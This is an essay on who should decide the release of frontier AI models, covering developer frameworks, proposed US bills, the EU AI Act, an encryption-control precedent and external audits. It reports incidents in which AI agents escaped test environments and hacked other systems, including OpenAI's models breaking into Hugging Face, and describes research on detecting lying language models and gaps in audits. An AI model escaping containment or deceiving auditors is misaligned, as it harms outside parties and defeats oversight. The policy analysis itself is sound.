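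All three companies explain a good deal, and some of their executives answer to directors who could stop them. But directors are part of the company and responsible for its success. Under these policies, people whom a model might harm have no right to appeal. Part of this may be changing, because companies now also write frameworks to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, is meant to satisfy rules in California and the European Union.

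### Competition and the conflict of interest

A developer earns money from the models it releases and falls behind competitors while it waits. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped the promise in February 2026. An executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

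Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops and the others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace of development, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It therefore separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay development or deployment in some cases, such as when it has a highly capable model, no competitor is close, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

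On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to its work, whether or not other companies did the same. But his plan relied on agreements to limit the pace of progress, first among companies in democratic countries, with the government support he thought they would need, and later among governments worldwide.

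*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, supported the direction but thought the details needed work. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that antitrust enforcers might object if rivals agreed to slow down.

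The leaders' view that companies must slow down together had appeared earlier in the year, when Amodei and Hassabis suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators' involvement. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which described intense pressure on each company not to slow down unilaterally and asked the US government to help develop ways to slow down jointly. OpenAI's two-week pause shows that a company can stop some work alone for a short time, but it is unclear whether a company could sustain a much longer pause.

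If the executives are right, the case for leaving the decision to them is weaker, because a developer may know what it ought to restrict and still feel unable to restrict it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but points out that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf would let public regulation set the pace rather than the industry.

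Later events give some support to this scepticism. In early November the nonprofit evaluator METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine internal data and interview staff, found that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Two weeks later Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest stock market listing on record. METR's review overlapped with Amodei's appeal, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they support the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell how much each one mattered.

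### Who counts as trusted

Good intentions are also of limited use without a procedure. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, found that companies' decisions about who could use a model, and how, were often ad hoc and opaque. They observed that OpenAI's framework at the time proposed restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for trust. They thought Anthropic had made a start, since its policy at least mentioned tiered access.

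OpenAI has since rewritten that framework, but the current policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have the same weakness. Anthropic allows exemptions from some safeguards for "trusted users" without defining them. Its 2024 plan listed two criteria, the applicant's overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use, but not the evidence that would establish either. Google DeepMind also leaves "trusted testers" undefined. It may skip its usual assessment of dangerous capabilities before giving a model to "a small number" of them, if the unnamed governance function accepts the risk.

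Kembery and Reed propose that companies fill in a grid. The rows list groups of users, such as governments, auditors, researchers and the public, and the columns list kinds of access, from a chat window to downloadable weights. For each combination, the company would test what the model lets that group do, weigh the risks against the benefits, and commit in advance to conditions for granting or withdrawing access. The definitions would have to be clear enough for outside watchdogs to notice a breach. Companies already vet users through programmes such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing. However, rejected applicants can't learn from Kembery and Reed's framework which standard they failed to meet or who could reconsider the decision.

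### The unilateralist's curse

Leaving the decision to each developer would cause trouble even if every developer were careful, public-spirited and free of commercial pressure. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. Each member honestly estimates whether the step would do more good than harm, and some estimates are wrong. Because any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all, and the group acts more often than it should.

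Suppose five developers have each built a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41%. With ten developers, it would be about 65%.

A rule that lets any one developer block a release has the opposite fault of blocking safe models. If five developers each independently have a 0.1 probability of wrongly judging a safe model dangerous, the group blocks a useful model 41% of the time. The table shows both kinds of mistake for a group of this size.

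| Rule | A dangerous model gets out | A safe model stays locked up |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one can block | 0.001% | 41% |

Real developers use similar tests and read the same research, so their errors are not independent. If all five always made the same mistakes, the risk under the first rule would fall to 10%. Commercial pressure, however, increases the risk. If it raised each developer's chance of error to 20%, the risk with independent errors would be 67%.

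Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest three remedies. First, the members can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. Second, if they can't, each can treat the others' restraint as evidence that her own judgement may be wrong. Suppose one developer thinks a model is safe and four equally reliable ones independently think it is dangerous. Starting from even odds, the probability that it is dangerous is then 99.9%. The inference is weaker in practice because a rival may be holding back for commercial reasons. Third, members can defer to a majority or a designated institution even when they disagree with it. Hassabis has proposed an industry-wide body that might play this role. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, the body would test frontier models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

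How much the curse matters depends on how a developer releases its model. If one of the five publishes its weights, the other four cannot restore the restriction, much as the Brown University copy of GPT-2 undercut OpenAI's delay. With structured access, the overoptimistic developer can still withdraw the model if it notices its mistake.

But rivals may not wait for that. If a similar model with weaker safeguards is already available, Google DeepMind counts this as a reason to think its own release adds little risk. Anthropic allows a comparable argument if its board and trust approve. So the first developer to misjudge a model may also lower the standard that others apply to theirs.

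## The case for government authority over release

One careless developer can lower the standard for all the others, but a government can hold every company to the same standard. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, considers voluntary promises insufficient because companies are under pressure to keep up with their rivals, which he calls a "collective action problem" (MeriTalk, *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*).

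*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an example of the gap such promises leave: Meta released the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

The United States still relies mainly on companies' promises. In September 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, signed an accord on AI regulation with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits.

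### Why the decision might belong to a state

A developer and its customers agree on terms, but a dangerous model may harm people who have dealt with neither. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in the test that led OpenAI's models to break into its systems. Because outsiders bear much of the risk, a developer may profit from releasing a model that leaves society worse off.

Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion and has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so unless users gain more than $3 billion, the release does more harm than good on average. But a company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion. Releasing the model still leaves it $1 billion ahead on average, even if the courts work perfectly. A government can stop the release or require safeguards first.

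Governments also know things about attackers that companies don't. A developer can test whether its model helps a novice grow a virus, but it has no intelligence service to find out who is trying. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive at Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress he had been unaware of this. But the government was slow to use what it knew. Commerce Department agents had investigated Megaspeed for suspected smuggling in 2025, but the department added it to its export blacklist only in November 2026.

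The last argument is that governments are more accountable than companies. Voters can remove a government that restricts too much or too little, and a court can overturn an unlawful order. People harmed by a company have no comparable power over its board. The argument is weaker for people abroad, who can be affected by an American decision but have no vote in the United States.

### Approval before release

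Most laws on frontier AI do not yet let governments decide what is released. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks. Such laws require companies to explain themselves but leave release decisions to them. Three proposals in the US Congress would go further, but none had become law by early December 2026.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing system, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system, and independent organizations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law.

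Under a licensing system, a model stays unreleased until the agency approves it. An overworked agency therefore delays harmless models as well as dangerous ones. A company can normally ask a court to review a US agency's refusal, but the model usually stays off the market in the meantime. Requiring approval before release also doesn't address dangers that arise inside the company, such as the test in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

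Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed requiring AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. Her framework, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), would also require federal approval before high-risk systems are released. Chartering companies would give the government much more leverage than a veto over individual models, but also much more opportunity to abuse that leverage.

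### Power to block a model after evaluation

The FRONTIER Act reverses the default. A developer could release a model unless the government stepped in. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how an order to stop a model would work in that version:

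1. The biggest developers would hire a government-licensed organization to assess their safeguards, with access to unredacted records.
2. If the assessors found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
3. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
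4. A final order would require a written finding and would expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding.
5. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. A single violation lasting all 45 days of an order could cost up to $450 million, which is small next to the more than $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November. The threat of prosecution would probably matter more to the richest companies than the fines.

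The threshold for an order is high. The model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If the risk is that the model will help someone build a weapon, the help must be "not otherwise publicly available", so the legal test includes marginal risk. The Hugging Face breach would have justified an order only if officials could show that the same models posed an imminent risk of harm on this scale.

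The time limits, the quick hearing and the burden on the government resemble the safeguards that the judges demanded in Bernstein's encryption case. But the Secretary could stop a model without first going to court, so the developer would have to bring the challenge to the order.

Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July bill would have barred states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers. The revision would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

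### Evaluators inside companies, and liability

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy have published it as a discussion draft. Evaluators can find dangers but need someone with the power to act on them, so the draft requires models to meet government safety standards and lets the Commerce Secretary block any that seem unacceptably dangerous. It would also include civil penalties for violations and due process for companies, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

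The draft would also let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. Their main complaint is that, while the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

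Under a liability system, nobody has to approve or block anything. The SAFE draft would make a developer liable for unintended actions that its model takes against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could sue, a court would decide, and either side could appeal. This spares officials from having to predict which models are dangerous, and it gives the developer a reason to use what it knows about its model. But because liability applies only after the harm, and a very large disaster raises the $100 billion problem described above, it suits frequent, moderate harms better than rare, enormous ones.

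Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. But Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in safety rules but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

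### Export control and the EU AI Act

Export control needs no new law, because the US Commerce Department can already require a licence before anyone sends a listed technology abroad or shares it with certain foreigners in the United States. The June letter that led Anthropic to shut down its Mythos and Fable models was based on this kind of power. More often, the department restricts the chips that developers need. In November it issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

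The European Union has the broadest powers already in force over general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Its AI Act puts the European Commission, the EU's executive, in charge of supervising these models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also order a recall, though that can't work for weights that have already been downloaded.

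| | US FRONTIER Act (July version) | EU AI Act | US export controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce | The European Commission | The Commerce Department, with other agencies |
| Trigger for action | An imminent catastrophic risk | A breach of the Act, or a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | A listed item, or a risky destination, user or purpose |
| Appeal | A quick hearing, then federal courts | A chance to respond, then the EU's courts | An appeal within the department; little access to courts |
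| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day; criminal charges if wilful | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Civil fines; $1 million and 20 years in prison if wilful |

The Commission soon had a case in which to use its powers, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

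Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to this kind of testing. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the break-in to another company's computers was real. However, the Act defines such testing as a trial for a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, and the developers had meant to keep their tests inside one.

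The Commission could also cite the Act's duties for models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models, whose failures could do harm across the EU. Developers must assess and reduce the risks that may come from "the development" of these models, as well as from their sale and use. It would be odd to impose this duty and then exempt everything that happens during development. A company could reply that the duty begins only when a model is on the market. If that reading prevails, the Act will not cover the period in which models escaped. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by explicitly covering development and internal use.

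### The precedent of cryptography

The US government has tried once before to control the spread of powerful software that was also useful to ordinary people. During the Cold War it classified encryption as a munition, mainly so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. When companies began to sell encryption to the public, officials decided which products could be exported based on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message.

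Each additional bit in an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about 1.1 trillion, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1992 the US government agreed to let companies export certain 40-bit products after a quick review. Stronger products generally needed an export licence. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version to Americans and a 40-bit version to most of the world.

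The limit slowed the spread of strong encryption in mass-market software because many companies sold the weak version everywhere to avoid maintaining two. This presumably made eavesdropping easier for several years, though how much useful intelligence it produced is still mostly secret. The limit did little to stop anyone determined to get better protection. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991, and his supporters later exported the source code legally by printing it as a book.

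Computers soon became fast enough to break keys that the limit allowed. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in eight days using machines at the institutions where he worked. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a computer for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Meanwhile, foreign companies sold encryption that American companies could not export. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

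The government loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list, and allowed exports of 56-bit products by companies that promised to develop products with a way for authorities to recover keys. Few customers wanted products with key recovery. The government dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998, and in January 2000 it allowed exports of most retail products with keys of any length after a single review. Industry lobbying, lawsuits such as Bernstein's and the needs of online commerce all added to the pressure for looser controls.

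Weak encryption designed to comply with US export controls remained in use after the controls ended. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that an attacker could trick many servers into using this export-grade encryption and then break it. The researchers could compromise connections to 7% of the million most popular secure websites. The people at risk by then included those in the United States, whom the controls had been meant to protect.

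Publishing the limit let companies tell whether their products needed a licence, and let outsiders prove that the number was out of date. Critics can't prove the same of the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409, the basis for the government's review of frontier models.

AI differs from encryption in ways that help both sides of the argument. Key length measures fairly well how hard a sound cipher is to break by guessing, but no similar number measures how dangerous an AI model is, so officials have a harder job restricting models than they had restricting encryption. On the other hand, a few programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics and run it on a home computer, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips that governments can track. Governments largely lose this advantage once somebody publishes the model's weights.

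The harms also differ. Encryption mostly protects its user, and it harmed governments mainly by reducing the number of messages they could read. Some AI models can carry out attacks, so controls on AI would not necessarily be misguided even though controls on encryption came to look that way. Still, technical limits on AI seem to need an expiry date or a regular review, as those on encryption did, because the people who set a limit will be slow to admit that it no longer works.

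### Expertise and capture

Officials may not know enough to decide. Developers have the models and most of the specialists, and they can pay much higher salaries. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the bill's July version, argues that the bill did too little to set up the office that would carry it out. If government staff can't judge the evidence, companies will end up making the decisions for them.

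Supporters of government authority reply that much of this expertise comes from access to the models. An earlier bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would have created a federal testing programme partly to give lawmakers their own evidence. Under the SAFE draft, evaluators would learn about new models at the same time as the companies' own staff. This reply is convincing if the government can recruit evaluators and keep them from treating the job as a way to get hired by the companies they inspect.

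Established companies could also shape the rules to keep competitors out. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, accepts that many people in the industry sincerely worry about safety. But he notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors, which gives them a commercial reason to want restrictions.

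Companies can also use their influence to weaken rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) examined a leaked bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers in October. He found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after the criticism. On 30 November Amodei published a tougher outline, which would let the government block models that failed independent tests and might impose a 60- to 90-day wait before a company used a powerful new model to develop its successor.

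One remedy is to put the heaviest duties on the largest companies. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires continuous outside assessment only for developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending, so start-ups would not have to pay for it. This protects small competitors better than it protects the regulator, which would still depend on a handful of rich companies for information.

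### Political misuse and models from abroad

A government that can block dangerous models can also threaten a company it dislikes, or favour a friendly one. The June letter to Anthropic showed how quickly officials can cut off access. Trump's dealings with Nvidia are worrying in a different way. Lau and colleagues report that he lobbied the company's directors to reinstate Huang as chief executive in November, while his administration was deciding which of Nvidia's chips could go to China. Officials who have a personal or political interest in a company are poor judges of its products, even when they happen to decide correctly.

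The best protection is a narrow power with a short time limit, written reasons and an independent judge. The July version of the FRONTIER Act has all of these and would also send every order to Congress. It would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could still restrict a model under export law by giving a different reason, such as competition with China. To prevent this, Congress would have to tighten the older powers as well as create new ones.

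Finally, no government controls what developers publish in other countries. Tom's Hardware cites a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight competitors, many of them Chinese, were just over four months behind the best closed American models. If the US government blocks an American model and an equally capable Chinese one appears online four months later, the restriction has delayed access to that capability by four months, at some cost to American companies.

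A state still has some influence over foreign developers. The EU's rules bind American companies that sell models in Europe, and controls on chips can raise the cost of training a competing model. Governments can also stop domestic companies from hosting a dangerous foreign model, though they can't stop every individual from downloading it. Anything stronger would need an agreement between states, and Özcan and colleagues found no international consensus on open-weight models in 2025. At that year's AI summit in Paris, 64 signatories endorsed a declaration, but the United States and Britain did not.

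## The case for independent checks and divided authority

Companies have commercial reasons to release too much, and officials can have political reasons to restrict the wrong things. People who take the fourth position conclude that nobody, however capable or well-meaning, should be the sole judge of a dangerous technology. They would give the powers to build, check and stop it to different parties, so that each has a chance to catch the others' mistakes.

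### Five options from biology

Biologists faced this problem before AI researchers did. Australian scientists trying to make a contagious contraceptive for mice added one gene to a mild mousepox virus and accidentally created a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. They published the result in 2001. Standard textbooks described the technique, and someone with access to smallpox might have used it to make a strain that vaccines could not stop.

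Miller and Selgelid (2007), in *Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences*, set out five options for who should decide about such work.

| Option | Who decides whether university research goes ahead | Who decides on publication | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The scientist's autonomy | The researcher | The researcher and the journal editor | None |
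| 2. Institutional control | The university's biosafety committee | The researcher and the editor | Physical security |
| 3. Institutional and governmental control | The university's biosafety committee | The researcher and the editor | Physical security, training, staff checks and laboratory licences |
| 4. An independent authority | Biosafety committees, with the authority as final judge | The same | Similar to option 3, plus a code of conduct |
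| 5. Government control | Biosafety committees, with the government as final judge | The same | Similar to option 3, under the government |

Miller and Selgelid reject the first option partly because scientists lack the information to judge the risk. For example, the danger of the mousepox paper depended on whether terrorists could obtain smallpox, perhaps from old Soviet stocks, and the details were secret. Scientists also need publications to advance their careers. The second option leaves out licences, staff checks and compulsory training, and has no compensating advantage over the third. Miller and Selgelid reject full government control because governments tend to give security too much weight and extend their own reach, and may want to keep some of their own research secret.

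Miller and Selgelid didn't choose between the remaining options, the third and fourth, because they thought somebody would first have to design the institutions in more detail. Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014), in *Antipodal Biosecurity?*, later proposed a different division of authority. Scientists could regulate publication themselves, but federal funding would require independent review by people with social and political as well as biological expertise.

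An independent authority would separate the judge from the people who want to publish, and its members could see secret intelligence. But it would again be a single gatekeeper, because it could overrule any committee below it and the government could not normally overrule it. The third option spreads the decisions more widely, though no outsider could stop a university scientist from publishing. *The dual use of research ethics committees* notes that scientists can often check each other's results without full transparency, so giving an outsider that power need not prevent such checks.

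### Three questions about control

In AI, different people already hold the powers to build, check and stop, but no structure connects them, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*. Companies build and decide, outside evaluators can look and warn, and governments can regulate only within their borders. Rosenbacke and colleagues want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

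1. Who inside the organization can refuse, and who answers for a decision to go ahead?
2. Which outsiders check that decision, and what can they do if they disagree with it?
3. What happens once AI is building new AI too fast for anyone to check?

They count an answer only if it names a person with the authority to decide, gives the date when the arrangement took or will take effect, and includes a number that others can check, such as how many decisions changed after somebody objected. The answer must also describe a stop that someone has used or tested, or state that nobody has done either.

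OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 would help the company answer the first question, because it did stop something. The pause would not help with the second, because no outsider could have ordered or extended it.

Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access goes further, and the company has compared the idea to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervisors don't depend on a bank's goodwill for their pay, and that they can move from questions to warnings to orders, and eventually freeze a product or block a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a similar team inside each AI company, with independent funding and the power to stop the company from training models above a set amount of computing power, releasing models above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a test environment.

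To answer the third question, a company would publish how long each generation of models took to build and how long an independent team needed to complete a review it had defined in advance. The company would also state what it must finish before taking the next step. Neither number measures safety, since a long review can still be bad, but comparing them could show whether the checks are falling behind. Before the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July.

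A company could publish these answers without waiting for its rivals. Giving an outsider the power to stop the company would require a contract, and eventually a law. The evidence that any of this would work is mainly by analogy. Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, and concede that these are "principles, not proof". Three of the four authors also work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

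### What an external audit can establish

The most developed of the proposed checks is external audit, in which people independent of a company test its safety and security claims using non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The paper's cost figures are rough estimates.

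| Level | Time and access | Cost | What auditors can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to a model's internals, decision records, staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
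| 3. High | Years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tests of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in cryptography |

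In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level of auditing for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible, which leaves the lower two, where auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

An auditor can also misjudge a company even after assessing one of its models correctly. She might examine the safest product and never see a riskier internal one, or test settings that the company changes a week later. Safe components can combine into an unsafe system, and a company may defend its public service well but protect the underlying model weights poorly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole organization, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the facts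 behind them change.

Practice can fall well short of this. After the Hugging Face breach, METR carried out the only external investigation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, with seven questions agreed in advance. Even the lowest level of assurance normally takes weeks. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because its reporting duty centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

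### Access, data and computing power

Auditors usually ask for more access to models, and companies resist to protect their trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues tested how much access helps, and whether more data or computing power could replace it. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internals each probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was.

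The first task was to measure bias, defined as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers built 1,650 small models for this. With moderately large probes, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, where the largest possible gap is 1, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, and an auditor mainly needs enough of them.

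The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by reporting the model's answer to a different question. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes given only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or how much data they had. Also giving them the raw score behind the prediction raised their scores by 0.08 on average. Access to the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05.

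The third task was to detect lies told by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. More data made up for much of the missing access to the models' internals, but not all of it. Without that access, the best probes scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000.

The researchers had trained these probes on models instructed to lie. When they tested the probes on other kinds of lie, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where a model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Extra access sometimes made results worse, perhaps because the probes had learned peculiarities of their training examples.

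An auditor that scores well at detecting familiar lies therefore can't certify that a model is honest. The exact figures may not hold for frontier systems, especially the figures from the first two tasks, which used tiny models. But the differences between the tasks suggest that an audit contract should specify the access, data and computing power the auditor gets for each question it must answer.

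### Who pays, who appoints and what the public sees

Auditors who depend on their clients for money may try to please them. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which paid it millions, and neither firm survived the scandal. Forbidding payments that depend on the audit's result isn't enough, because the auditor may also hope for the next contract.

In other industries, auditors' independence comes into question when one client supplies more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Auditors would find it hard to stay below that threshold in frontier AI, which has few potential clients. Even with six clients paying equal fees, a firm that did no other work would get about 17% of its income from each.

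Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying auditors from a common fund that the companies finance and an independent body runs. Brundage and colleagues also consider payment by insurers, regulators or large business customers. They note that insurers have a strong reason to want accurate findings. They find too little evidence to recommend one model, but want progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026.

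A company that appoints its own auditor can look for a lenient one. To make this harder, Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies, which could accredit firms, inspect their work and withdraw their credentials. Auditors would still depend partly on AI companies, because they need the company's help to understand what they see, and many qualified people have worked for an AI company or may want to.

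Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over what to leave out. METR has tried something similar. It read an unredacted safety document so that it could comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

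### The White House Accord

The voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 includes external audit among its four layers, which the National Law Review describes as follows:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it could hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
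3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord includes no penalty and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It doesn't define independence, set out how companies should choose auditors, or require anyone to publish the audit results. It also doesn't specify what the committee must do about a serious problem. However, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a federal task force, announced on 4 October, will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

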